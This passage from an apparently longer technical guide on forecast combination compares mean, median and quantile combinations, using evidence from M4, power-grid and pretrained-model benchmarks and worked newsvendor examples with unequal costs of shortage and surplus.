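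The best-known case is the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 series. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an entry that took the median of four standard methods: exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives less weight to older ones; complex exponential smoothing, a variant that allows non-linear trends; ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and recent errors; and a version of the theta method, which combines a straight long-run trend with a line that exaggerates short-run movements. The entry came sixth for point forecasts, ahead of many more elaborate ones.

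With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two. If no method were more extreme than the others, each would be in the middle pair half the time. For the yearly series, complex exponential smoothing was in the middle pair only 27.5% of the time.

Petropoulos and Svetunkov also computed the mean of the same four methods, and they used two error measures. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the outcome. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error by the average error, on past data, of a naive forecast that repeats the last value from the same season. The table shows how much each alternative's error exceeded the median's, so a negative number means that the alternative was better.

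| Series | Complex exponential smoothing alone, sMAPE | Mean of the four, sMAPE | Mean of the four, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10.8% | 0.9% | −0.1% |
| Quarterly | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 6.7% | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Weekly | 21.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Daily | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hourly | 124.2% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| All | 8.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Over the whole M4 competition, a mean of the same four methods would have scored almost the same as the median, so the entry's sixth place came from the four methods and the decision to combine them. The exception was the hourly series, where complex exponential smoothing had more than twice the error of the combination and its bad forecasts made up a quarter of the mean. M4 had only 414 hourly series, too few to noticeably change the overall score. For a planner with similar data, the median would have been more accurate than the mean by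 16% or 5.7%, depending on the measure.

Other work on large collections supports the same conclusion, including Jose and Winkler's small gains from trimming and winsorizing. Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone (2014) combined neural network forecasts by the mean, the median and the mode. Because the forecasts could all be different, they found the mode by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each forecast and adds up the bumps. The mode is the highest point of the sum. For the planner's seven forecasts, with bumps a few units wide, the mode is about 100, and the 480 has no effect on it. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Kourentzes and colleagues found that the mean was the most sensitive of the three to extreme values and the mode the least, and thought that forecasters had neglected both the mode and the median.

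In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) compared the mean and the median on 716 weekly series of voltage disturbances, such as flicker and harmonic distortion, from the German and Estonian transmission grids. They fitted eight models to 105 weeks of each series and forecast the next 52. They then combined the forecasts from each of the 247 possible pools of two or more models by the mean, by the median, and by two sets of weights based on the models' accuracy.

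The best of the 988 combinations was the median of four models, with an sMAPE of 17.68%. Weighting the same four models by accuracy gave 17.74% and 17.77%. Their mean was not among the five best combinations, so its sMAPE was at least 17.77%. The best single model had an sMAPE of 18.22%. The median was the most common method among the hundred best combinations, but Domagk and colleagues judge that the choice of models mattered more than the combination method.

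Domagk and colleagues based the weights on the models' accuracy over the same 52 weeks they used for scoring. This should have favored the weighted combinations, but the median still beat them. However, the winning combination was the best of 988 candidates on those weeks, so its 3% lead over the best single model is probably too optimistic.

On the 50 datasets of Bosch and colleagues, the median ranked ahead of the mean for both point and quantile forecasts, so they chose it to represent the simple averages. For point forecasts, it was the most accurate of eight representative methods on 7 datasets, although most of the others had learned from past data. Learning did not always help, since their best non-linear combination, which used boosted decision trees, had errors 3.3% larger than the median's.

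### Pretrained models

Since about 2024, forecasters have also been able to combine pretrained time-series models, which learn from a very large collection of series and then forecast a new one without further training. Several companies publish such models. The usual benchmark for comparing them is GIFT-Eval, which has 97 forecasting tasks and a public leaderboard.

In *TimeCopilot*, Garza and Rosillo (2025) took the median of forecasts from three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, and reported the best overall performance among the entries that others could reproduce. They chose the median because it is robust to outliers and to the biases of particular models. The run cost about $24 in computing.

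That lead did not last. Ning, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRouter*, published a comparison in June 2026 that scores each method by its MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast, averaged over the 97 tasks. Lower is better:

| Entry | Relative MASE |
|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.7158 |
| TimeCopilot | 0.7051 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.7050 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 |
| TSOrchestra, which uses a language model to combine forecasts | 0.6768 |
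| TimeRouter | 0.6765 |

If the TimeCopilot entry is the median ensemble that Garza and Rosillo described, then the median of three models was 1% less accurate than the best of them and no better than the second best. That can easily happen when the three models make similar errors. The table has no entry for the mean of the same three models, so it doesn't show whether the mean would have been more accurate.

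The methods at the top of the table use past data to choose or weight models. TimeRouter estimates which of four pretrained models will be best for a given series, and uses a weighted average when the estimate is uncertain or the models nearly agree. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that an ensemble with learned weights ranked first on the leaderboard in May 2026. The ensemble had separate weights for each of twenty combinations of data frequency and horizon, and the weights were far from equal. On average, the Toto family of models received 39% of the weight, Chronos-2 received 32%, and four other models shared the rest.

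Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Synapse*, argue that fixed rules such as the median cannot adapt as the best model changes from one time step to the next. With perfect hindsight, a forecaster who always picked the best model in the pool would switch models at about 45% of steps on energy series and at more than half on transport series. Das, Goyal and colleagues report that their method, which adjusts the weights at each step, beat the other popular ways of combining forecasts.

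The switching figures are weaker evidence than they look. If six models were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best one in hindsight would change at five steps in six, and no method could use those changes to improve its forecasts. Switching helps only if past errors predict which model will be best next. The leaderboard suggests that they do, to a modest extent, since TimeRouter's error is 3% lower than that of Chronos-2 alone.

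Some top-ranked systems still use simple averages. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026), which placed third of 130 entries on 14 September 2026, picks a model or a small blend for each task and then keeps that choice fixed. It weights the models in each blend equally, because estimated weights add noise and Thierry and Rochet preferred to use their limited data to choose the models. The final system has 54 blends, and 23 of them contain only two models, for which the mean and the median are the same.

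### Why the verdicts differ

**Wild forecasts.** The previous section compared the cost of the median's lower efficiency with the cost of one bad feed. The same comparison can be made for a pool of any size. Let each of $n$ models have its own independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that each model also fails now and then, with probability $p$, and misses by a further $W$ units, upwards as often as downwards. These failures add $pW^2/n$ to the expected squared error of the mean. The median hardly moves, but its lower efficiency costs it $c\,\sigma^2/n$, where $c$ is about 0.19 for four models, 0.38 for ten and 0.52 for forty. Both costs shrink at the same rate as the pool grows, so $n$ cancels, and the median is more accurate when

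$$p > c\left(\frac{\sigma}{W}\right)^2.$$

If a failure is five times as large as an ordinary error, the median of four models is more accurate than the mean when each model fails more than about once in 130 forecasts. With forty forecasters, each would have to fail more than about once in 50 forecasts. Errors that all the models share do not change whether the median or the mean is more accurate.

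This fits the evidence fairly well. Professional economists seldom submit absurd forecasts, and the Philadelphia Fed's staff remove the ones they find. The automatic methods in M4 had no such supervision, and one of them often failed on the hourly series. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely to be too high or too low. If they all err in the same direction, they also bias the mean by $pW$, which adding more models cannot remove, so the case for the median is stronger.

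In a small pool, the gap between the mean and the median is mostly noise. In a large pool, the noise averages out and the remaining gap reflects skew in the forecasts, as with the ox. Which of the two is closer to the outcome then depends on why the long tail is there, as in the previous section's lopsided pool, and the reason can differ from one variable to the next. This may be why the mean beat the median in 21 tests and lost none for the GDP price index, but won 4 and lost 14 for housing starts. Mboup and Wurtzel did not test this explanation.

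**The error measure.** The Philadelphia Fed used squared error. The studies of M4, the power grids and the pretrained models used absolute errors in one form or another, and absolute error can favour the median even when nothing has gone wrong. Take that lopsided pool again,

90, 92, 94, 96, 100, 115, 134,

with its median of 96 and mean of 103. Suppose that the models happen to describe the uncertainty about demand exactly, so that tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be any of the seven numbers. The median then has an average absolute error of 10.4 and the mean 12.3. Their root mean squared errors are 16.4 and 14.8. A judge who uses absolute error will report that the median is 15% better, and a judge who uses squared error will report that the mean is 10% better, from the same forecasts and the same outcomes.

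When forecasts are wild instead of merely lopsided, squared error favours the median more than absolute error does, because squaring magnifies the mean's largest errors. Suppose the mean misses by 10 units on 99 days and by 54 on the hundredth, while the median misses by 10.2 every day. The median's error is then 2% lower by average absolute error and 10% lower by root mean squared error. So if the mean still wins in a study that uses squared error, as it did in the Philadelphia Fed's for nominal GDP and prices, the pool probably contained few wild forecasts.

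## Which quantile does an unequal cost of error call for?

Squared error and absolute error penalize a forecast ten units too high and one ten units too low equally, but for most planners the two errors have different costs. If a missing unit costs a grocer 9 and a surplus unit costs 1, the grocer should stock the 0.9 quantile of demand, the quantity that demand stays below on 90% of days. The 0.9 quantile of the models' forecasts is a different number, and the two can be far apart.

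### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Suppose a product costs the planner 2, sells for 11 and fetches 1 if left over. The unit cost of shortage, $b$, is then 9 in lost profit, and the unit cost of surplus, $h$, is 1.

To find the right order, the planner can ask of each further unit whether it is worth buying. Take the eleven past days from the first section, on which demand differed from the median forecast by −9 to +13 units. Adding those differences to tomorrow's median forecast of 101 gives eleven equally likely demands:

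92, 94, 96, 98, 100, 101, 102, 104, 106, 109, 114

With an order of 106, two of the eleven demands are higher. A 107th unit therefore saves 9 × 2/11 = 1.64 on average and costs 1 × 9/11 = 0.82, so it is worth buying. The same is true of the 108th and 109th. With an order of 109, only one demand is higher. A 110th unit would save 0.82 and cost 0.91, so the planner stops at 109.

If $F(z)$ is the probability that demand is at or below the order $z$, the planner stops where the expected saving on shortage equals the expected cost of surplus:

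$$b\,(1-F(z))=h\,F(z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(z)=\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical fractile, here 9/10. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor*, write the planner's cost as

$$b\max(y-z,0)+h\max(z-y,0),$$

which is $b+h$ times the pinball loss at level $b/(b+h)$. An order five units short costs 45, for instance, and the pinball loss at 0.9 is 4.5. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

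The two costs affect the order only through their ratio. If shortage costs three times as much as surplus, the quantile level is 0.75. If the two cost the same, it is 0.5, the median, and if surplus costs three times as much, it is 0.25.

Yuan and Wang also work out the rule for demand that equals a prediction based on known features, such as the weather and the day of the week, plus random noise. The best order is then the prediction plus the quantile of the noise at the critical fractile. The amount added depends on how noisy demand is, not on the number of models or the distance between them.

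### Taking the 0.9 quantile across the models

Jiang and colleagues recommend the cross-model quantile for the same purpose, so that the forecasts "align with a target service level". A service level is the share of days on which the stock covers demand.

The newsvendor rule needs a quantile of demand, but a pool of point forecasts shows only how much the forecasts disagree, and they can agree closely even when demand is very erratic.

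Suppose that shortage costs 9 and surplus 1, and that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20. The forecasts in a large pool are also normal, with the same mean as demand but a standard deviation of only 5. The 0.9 quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the right order is 25.6 units above the mean. The cross-model 0.9 quantile is only 6.4 units above it, and an order of that size covers demand on 63% of days.

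For an order $k$ standard deviations of demand above the mean, the expected cost is

$$(b+h)\,\sigma\,\big[\varphi(k)+k\,(\Phi(k)-\alpha)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of demand, $\alpha$ is the critical fractile, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At the median, $k$ is 0 and the cost is 10 × 20 × 0.399 = 79.8. At the cross-model quantile, $k$ is 0.32 and the cost is 58.2. At the true 0.9 quantile, it is 35.1. The table repeats the calculation for pools that disagree less or more, with demand unchanged:

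| Standard deviation of the forecasts | Cross-model 0.9 quantile, units above the mean | Service level | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 79.8 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 63% | 58.2 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 74% | 44.4 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 90% | 35.1 |
| 40 | 51.3 | 99.5% | 51.6 |

Every row has the same risk, so the right order is always 25.6 units above the mean. The cross-model quantile gives that order only when the disagreement among the models equals the outcome uncertainty.

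The advice does get the direction right. In this example, the cross-model quantile costs less than the median until the standard deviation of the forecasts passes about 62, three times that of demand. This makes the method easy to overrate. A planner who compared it with the median in a pool of forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 would see costs fall by 27% and might adopt it without learning that the right quantile would have cut them by 56%.

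The order also changes for reasons unrelated to demand. The cross-model 0.9 quantile falls if the planner adds ten near-copies of a central model, because the forecasts bunch together, and rises if the planner adds a few poor models that scatter widely.

An error in the cost estimates does much less harm. A planner who believes shortage costs 6 when it actually costs 9 will aim for the 0.857 quantile of demand and pay 36.0 instead of 35.1.

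### How well does disagreement track uncertainty?

Surveys of economists are the best place to compare uncertainty with disagreement, because some collect probabilities as well as point forecasts. A panellist might put a 30% chance on inflation between 1.5% and 2%, and a 40% chance on the next range up. The spread of one panellist's probabilities measures their uncertainty, and the spread of point forecasts across panellists measures disagreement. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, measure both at horizons of one to five years, using the European Central Bank's survey.

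Liberty Street Economics (2015), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the results of three such studies. Boero, Smith and Wallis used the Bank of England's survey, Rich and Tracy used the American one, and Rich, Song and Tracy used the European Central Bank's. If disagreement were a useful proxy for uncertainty, the two should rise and fall together. All three studies concluded that disagreement is a poor proxy.

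Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain why. They split each forecaster's error into a shared and an individual part, as in the earlier comparison of the mean and the median. The shared part, caused by shocks that hit everyone, does not show up as disagreement. If the two parts are unrelated, then

$$\text{average variance of a forecaster's error}=\text{disagreement}+\text{variance of the shared shock},$$

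with disagreement measured as a variance. In the example with standard deviations of 5 and 20, the sum is 25 + 400 = 425, and disagreement accounts for 6% of it. According to Lahiri and Sheng, the reliability of disagreement as a proxy therefore depends on how stable the forecasting environment is and how far ahead the forecasts look.

Adding forecasters helps little, because they share the same shocks. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds sharply diminishing gains from averaging more American forecasters, and explains this by the size of their errors and how strongly those errors depend on each other. In the example, the average of $k$ forecasts has an error variance of $400+25/k$, so the typical error falls only from 20.6 with one forecaster to 20 with a very large crowd.

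Disagreement can still carry some information about uncertainty. For US inflation, the consensus forecast has tended to miss by more when forecasters disagreed more. But the cross-model quantile requires disagreement to match uncertainty in size. Disagreement could rise and fall in exact proportion to uncertainty and still be only a quarter as large, as in the second row of the table.

A planner might instead use the whole sum as the measure of risk. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* recommends this for policymakers who rely on an average forecast, arguing that the variance of the average leaves out the risk in each individual forecast. For stock, the sum can overstate the risk, because individual errors largely cancel in the average of a big pool. With forecasts that have a standard deviation of 40, the sum is 2,000 and its square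 root is 44.7. A planner who ordered the pool's mean plus 1.28 times that root would hold 57 extra units and pay 57, even more than at the cross-model quantile.

The survey evidence comes from people who forecast national statistics, and a retailer's models may behave differently, but the planner can check this with a few lines of code. In the first section's pool, the six sound forecasts have a standard deviation of about 3.1, while the median's errors over the eleven past days have a standard deviation of about 6.6. The disagreement among the forecasts is therefore less than half as large as the uncertainty about the outcome.

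### When the cross-model quantile works

The method is sound when the members of the pool behave like draws from the distribution of the outcome. Suppose that tomorrow's demand could be slipped in among the $n$ forecasts and nobody could tell which number it was. It would then be equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the probability that it is at or below the $k$-th lowest forecast is

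$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The highest of nine such members covers demand on 90% of days, but the highest of seven covers it on only 87.5%, so no member of the smaller pool reaches the 0.9 quantile. Weather ensembles, which energy planners use, are designed to produce such members, as are simulations that include the random variation in demand. Point forecasts from seven different models ordinarily do not behave this way.

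The method can also work if the planner chooses the level from past costs instead of setting it equal to the service level. In the pool with a standard deviation of 40, the cheapest level is 0.74, which gives the correct order of 25.6 units above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10, the cheapest level is 0.995, so the planner would need about 200 models to expect one forecast that high. With a standard deviation of 5, only about one forecast in seven million is high enough. The highest forecast in a pool of seven would typically be about 7 units above the mean, and no level can give a larger order.

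A tuned level also stops working when disagreement changes. If the standard deviation of the forecasts falls from 40 to 20 while demand stays as variable as before, the 0.74 cross-model quantile drops to 12.8 units above the mean and the expected cost rises from 35.1 to 44.4. Such changes seem common in the surveys, since disagreement and uncertainty often move separately. The planner can instead use the same past record to work out how much to add to the median, as with the figure of 8 from the eleven days. This safety buffer can be any size and does not depend on how far apart the models are.

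### What happens to the protection

A quantile above the median can withstand fewer overshooting models. In a large pool, the formula given earlier for the breakdown point of the $k$-th lowest forecast becomes, at level $\alpha$,

$$\min(\alpha,\;1-\alpha),$$

which is 50% for the median, 25% for the 0.75 quantile and 10% for the 0.9 quantile.

In a small pool, a high quantile may give no protection against a forecast that is far too high. The interpolated 0.9 quantile of the planner's pool, 254.4, lies four tenths of the way from the sixth forecast to the seventh, so one such forecast is enough to spoil it. The planner would need eleven models for the interpolated 0.9 quantile to withstand one overshoot, and 31 for it to withstand three, as the median of seven models does. If each of seven models fails on 5% of days, independently of the others, and half of the failures are overshoots, at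 least one model overshoots on 16% of days.

The 0.9 quantile protects better against forecasts that are too low than against those that are too high. If five of the seven models forecast zero because of an empty data feed, the 0.9 quantile would still lie between the two sound forecasts. That may reassure a planner who fears shortages, but forecasts that are too high can still pull the combined forecast up.

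The median's guarantee, that it does at least as well as half the pool on every occasion, weakens in the same lopsided way. By the same reasoning, the $k$-th lowest of $n$ forecasts does at least as well as the $k$ forecasts at or below it when the outcome is higher, and at least as well as the $n-k+1$ forecasts at or above it when the outcome is lower. So on every occasion it matches or beats at least

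$$\min(k,\;n-k+1)$$

members of the pool, counting itself. At the 0.9 level in a large pool, that is nine tenths of the models on days when stock runs short, but only one tenth on days with a surplus. If losses are never negative, the combined forecast's loss is then at most 1.1 times the pool's average in a shortage and ten times the average in a surplus, compared with twice the average for the median.

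This table gives the cost of five orders based on the planner's seven forecasts, when shortage costs 9 and surplus costs 1. The fourth order uses the same interpolation as the third.

| Order | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 101 | 1 | 81 |
| Mean, 154.4 | 54.4 | 44.4 |
| Cross-model 0.9 quantile, 254.4 | 154.4 | 144.4 |
| Cross-model 0.9 quantile after deleting the corrupted forecast, 103.5 | 3.5 | 58.5 |
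| Median plus 8, 109 | 9 | 9 |

The last order takes its centre from the median, which the corrupted forecast does not move, and its margin from past misses.

### Other cost curves, and forecasts that already lean

The critical fractile applies when the cost per missing unit and the cost per surplus unit are each constant. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) lists two common alternatives to this linear loss. Asymmetric quadratic loss multiplies the squared error by a different constant on each side of zero. Linex loss rises roughly exponentially on one side and roughly linearly on the other.

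Squared costs change the best order even when the ratio of shortage to surplus costs stays the same. Suppose that the cost grows with the square of the error, nine times as steeply for shortages as for surpluses, and that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20, as before. The best order is then 17.2 units above the mean and covers demand on 81% of days, whereas costs proportional to the error would call for 25.6 units above the mean. The best order is lower because squaring gives large errors more weight, and a high order makes large surpluses frequent.

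The forecasts themselves may already allow for unequal costs. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching*, describes a study of American surveys by Elliott and colleagues in which close to 30% of individual forecasts of output growth were biased at the 5% significance level. On average, the forecasters were more likely to forecast growth too low than too high. The costs that best explained the forecasts were nearly symmetric for academics and more lopsided for economists in banking and industry. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) mentions the opposite tendency, over-predicted GDP growth, which has been interpreted as a sign that policymakers fear forecasting too low more than forecasting too high.

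Bias in forecasts does not prove that forecasters intend it. Monostoriné Grolmusz plots forecasts for eleven eastern European countries between 2007 and 2019. They were much too high before recessions, often too low before recoveries and about right in expansions. This pattern looks at least as much like a failure to foresee turning points as like a preference for erring in one direction.

The size of a bias in the forecasts matters more to a planner than its cause. If sales managers have each added 26 units to their forecasts to avoid empty shelves, and the planner adds another 26 for the same reason, the order ends up about 51 units above mean demand and costs 52 on average, the same as in the last row of the first table. The planner can avoid this by measuring past demand against the forecasts as the managers submitted them, because habitual padding then shows up as a negative average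 miss.

### Do unequal costs change the weights?

A planner who fits the models' weights to past data must choose which loss to minimise. The classic weights minimise squared error. When the models' errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to one over the variance of that model's errors. With two models whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20, the first gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%. Wang and colleagues give the general formula, which also uses the correlations between errors.

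Unequal costs need not change these weights. If the errors are jointly normal, every weighted combination also has normal errors, which differ only in centre and spread. The planner can correct the centre by adding a constant. At the best constant, the expected cost is $(b+h)\,\sigma\,\varphi(z_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the combination's errors and $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile at the critical fractile. Whatever $b$ and $h$ are, the combination with the smallest $\sigma$ has the lowest expected cost, and it also has the smallest squared error. The same holds whenever all combinations have errors of the same shape, which includes some fat-tailed distributions.

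*Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2004) shows that when the loss is asymmetric and the errors are skewed, the best weights can differ significantly from those for squared error. It also shows that familiar results can fail, such as the finding that an equal-weighted average beats the best single forecast.

A small example shows how. On nine days in ten, demand is 3.3 units below model A's forecast, and on the tenth it is 30 units above. Model B is the mirror image, with demand 3.3 units above its forecast on nine days and 30 below on the tenth. The two models' errors are unrelated. Both models are right on average, and both have a mean squared error of 100. The planner may add the best constant to any combination:

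| Combination | Mean squared error before adding a constant | Lowest expected cost, with shortage at 9 and surplus at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 100 | 30 |
| Half of each | 50 | 15 |
| Model B alone | 100 | 3.3 |

Squared error is lowest when the two models get equal weight, but the planner's costs are lowest with model B alone, because B's large errors are surpluses, which cost less than shortages. With model A, the planner must either stock 33 extra units every day and waste them on nine days in ten, or run short by 33 units on the tenth day. Either choice costs 30 on average.

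Chan and Pauwels (2023) conclude in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss* that absolute and squared error give the same weights in large samples, provided that the weights sum to one. In one of their examples, which combines two forecasts, one forecast gets a weight of 0.23 under either loss. When the two weights must instead sum to one half, which biases the combination, that forecast gets 0.16 under absolute error and 0.11 under squared error.

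For normal errors, the equivalence follows from the argument about shape. Chan and Pauwels state that it needs no assumption about the distribution, which is too strong. Suppose one model has normal errors and the other has errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, independent of the first model's and scaled to the same variance. Minimizing squared error gives each model half the weight. Minimizing absolute error gives about 63% to the fat-tailed model, which is usually closer to the outcome but occasionally much further away. Chan and Pauwels's fat-tailed simulations did not reveal this because all the errors came from one joint t-distribution, in which every combination has the same shape. In this example, though, equal weights raise the average absolute error by only about 3% over the best weights.

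Estimation matters more in small samples. Chan and Pauwels combined four forecasters from the European Central Bank's survey between 1999 and 2018, re-estimating the weights each quarter and scoring them on the second half of the period. For economic growth, weights fitted by absolute error had a 27% lower squared error than weights fitted by squared error. For unemployment, their squared error was 28% higher, and for inflation the two methods were within 3% of each other. The growth errors had far fatter tails than the others, mainly because of the 2008 financial crisis, and absolute error is less sensitive to extremes. The results are suggestive at most, since they rest on four forecasters and about 34 scored quarters.

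The planner can instead fit weights to their own costs. *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination* (2025) does this for weighted averages of models' probabilities and reports lower costs. Weights fitted to forecast quality did not always lead to better decisions, but weights fitted to a mixture of the two criteria consistently did, and they also improved the forecasts.

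How much better weights can reduce the planner's cost depends on how much error the models share. Elliott, in *Averaging and the optimal combination of forecasts* (2011), argues that when an outcome is hard to predict, the errors have a large common component and the best weights gain little over a plain average. In the earlier pool of ten models, with a shared error of 20 and individual errors of 10, the plain average has a typical error of 20.25. Weights that sum to one can't bring it below 20, so they can cut the planner's cost by at most 1.2%. Moving from the median to the right quantile of demand cuts that cost by more than half.

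## Should the models' quantiles be averaged, or their probabilities?

When models forecast a whole distribution of demand instead of a single number, a planner who wants to stock the 0.9 quantile has to combine their distributions. Averaging the quantiles gives a narrower distribution than averaging the probabilities, and so usually a smaller stock at a high service level. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that probability averaging is more common. Probability averaging tends to give distributions that are too wide when the models are good, while quantile averaging tends to give distributions that are too narrow when the models are overconfident.

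### Calibration and sharpness

If forecasts are well calibrated, demand stays below the 0.9 quantile on about 90% of days and below the 0.5 quantile on about half. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is, and it does not depend on the outcome. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) calls a distribution overconfident if it is too narrow for the outcomes and underconfident if it is too wide.

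A grocer who uses last year's distribution of demand as the forecast for every day may be well calibrated, but the forecast is of little use because it is the same for a wet Monday as for a sunny Saturday. A forecast of "between 99 and 101" is very sharp but badly calibrated if demand usually falls outside that range. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives the usual goal as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. The planner needs a record of past forecasts and actual demand to check calibration, because a single day can't show it.

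### Two models, two averages

Suppose models A and B forecast demand as normal distributions with means of 90 and 110, both with a standard deviation of 10. Their 0.9 quantiles are 102.8 and 122.8, so quantile averaging gives 112.8.

A normal distribution's quantile at any level is its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Averaging the two models' quantiles at every level therefore gives another normal distribution, with the average mean, 100, and the average standard deviation, 10. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the shape whenever the models' distributions differ only in location and scale.

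Probability averaging takes the average of the models' chances that demand stays at or below a given value. At 112.8, that chance is 98.9% for model A and 61.1% for model B, which average to 80%. The average reaches 90% at 118.5, where the two chances are 99.8% and 80.2%. The combined distribution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14.1. It is no longer normal. It has a broad, flat top, and it would have two humps if the models were further apart.

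In symbols, with $F_i$ for model $i$'s cumulative probability and $Q_i$ for its quantile,

$$F_{\text{prob}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(x),\qquad Q_{\text{quant}}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(\alpha).$$

You can draw a day's demand from the probability average by picking one model at random and drawing from its distribution. To draw from the quantile average, you pick a random level, say 0.73, and average every model's 0.73 quantile. Both methods give the same mean, which is the average of the models' means. But the gap between A and B adds to the spread of the probability average, because each draw comes from one model or the other, while each draw from the quantile average lies between A's and B's values at that level.

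Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, uses this picture to prove that

$$\text{Var}_{\text{prob}}=\text{average variance}+\text{variance of the means}\;\ge\;\text{average variance}\;\ge\;\text{Var}_{\text{quant}}.$$

For models A and B, the average variance is 100 and the variance of the means is also 100, so the probability average has a variance of 200. The quantile average has a variance of 100. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance unless all the models give the same distribution, in which case the variances are equal.

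When the models' distributions have the same shape, the spread of the quantile average does not depend on how far apart their means are. If model B's mean were 1,100 instead of 110, the quantile average would have a mean of 595 but still a standard deviation of 10. The cross-model quantile has the opposite weakness, as it reflects disagreement between the models but not the uncertainty in each model's forecast, while probability averaging reflects both.

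### A guarantee about cost

If a planner with unequal costs of error averages the models' quantiles at the critical fractile, the resulting order never costs more than the models' own orders would cost on average, whatever demand turns out to be. This follows from the mean's guarantee for convex losses, because the planner's cost is convex in the order and the combined order is the mean of the models' orders.

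Here are the costs for models A and B when shortage costs 9 and surplus costs 1:

| Demand | Model A's order, 102.8 | Model B's order, 122.8 | Average of the two costs | Quantile averaging, 112.8 | Probability averaging, 118.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 115 | 109.8 | 7.8 | 58.8 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| 130 | 244.8 | 64.8 | 154.8 | 154.8 | 103.5 |

Quantile averaging beats the models' average cost only when demand is 115, which is between their two orders. Larrick and Soll named this situation bracketing, according to *Forecasting* (2020). *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* requires that a scoring rule give a group's combined quantile a better score than a randomly chosen forecaster's quantile only when the forecasts bracket the outcome.

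Probability averaging has no such guarantee at a single fractile. When demand is 100, its order costs 18.5, more than the average of 12.8. But under either method, the combined forecast's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures error over the whole distribution, is at most the models' average CRPS. The CRPS squares the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome's (0 below the outcome and 1 above it) and adds up the squares over all values. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved this bound for probability averaging, and Taylor and Meng (2023) proved it for quantile averaging in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*.

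As with the mean of point forecasts, these guarantees help little when one broken model dominates the pool's average. They also do not help if every model is overconfident, because the models' orders at the 0.9 quantile, and therefore their average, then tend to be too low.

### How wide should the combined distribution be?

If every model is calibrated, both averages are too wide. For any set of forecasts,

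$$\text{average squared error of the models}=\text{squared error of their mean}+\text{disagreement},$$

with disagreement measured as a variance. Suppose the models' average squared error matches the average variance $V$ that they state, and let $D$ be their average disagreement. The mean of the forecasts then has an average squared error of $V-D$. If the models' distributions have the same shape and spread, quantile averaging gives a variance of $V$ and probability averaging gives $V+D$.

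*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three forecasts. The squared error of their mean averages 2.83, while the expected variance is 3.5 for the quantile average and about 4.17 for the probability average. Each figure exceeds the one before it by the forecasts' disagreement, $D$, which is 0.67. Probability averaging therefore overstates the variance by twice as much as quantile averaging, because it adds disagreement that combining the forecasts has partly averaged out.

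Overconfident models reverse this. If their squared errors exceed their stated variances by $D$ on average, quantile averaging gives the right variance. If the excess is $2D$, probability averaging does. The planner can compute the excess and $D$ from past forecasts, and the models' disagreement can also hint at overconfidence. If models A and B were always 20 units apart and each had an average squared error of 100, equal to its stated variance, their midpoint would always be exactly right. Nobody forecasts demand that well, so models that regularly disagree by this much while stating variances of 100 must be overconfident.

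Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities, using probability forecasts of US output growth and inflation from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The quantile average did better both when the probability average was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The second result is surprising because the quantile average is narrower, so it should do worse when the probability average is already too narrow. Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute this result to the shape of the quantile average.

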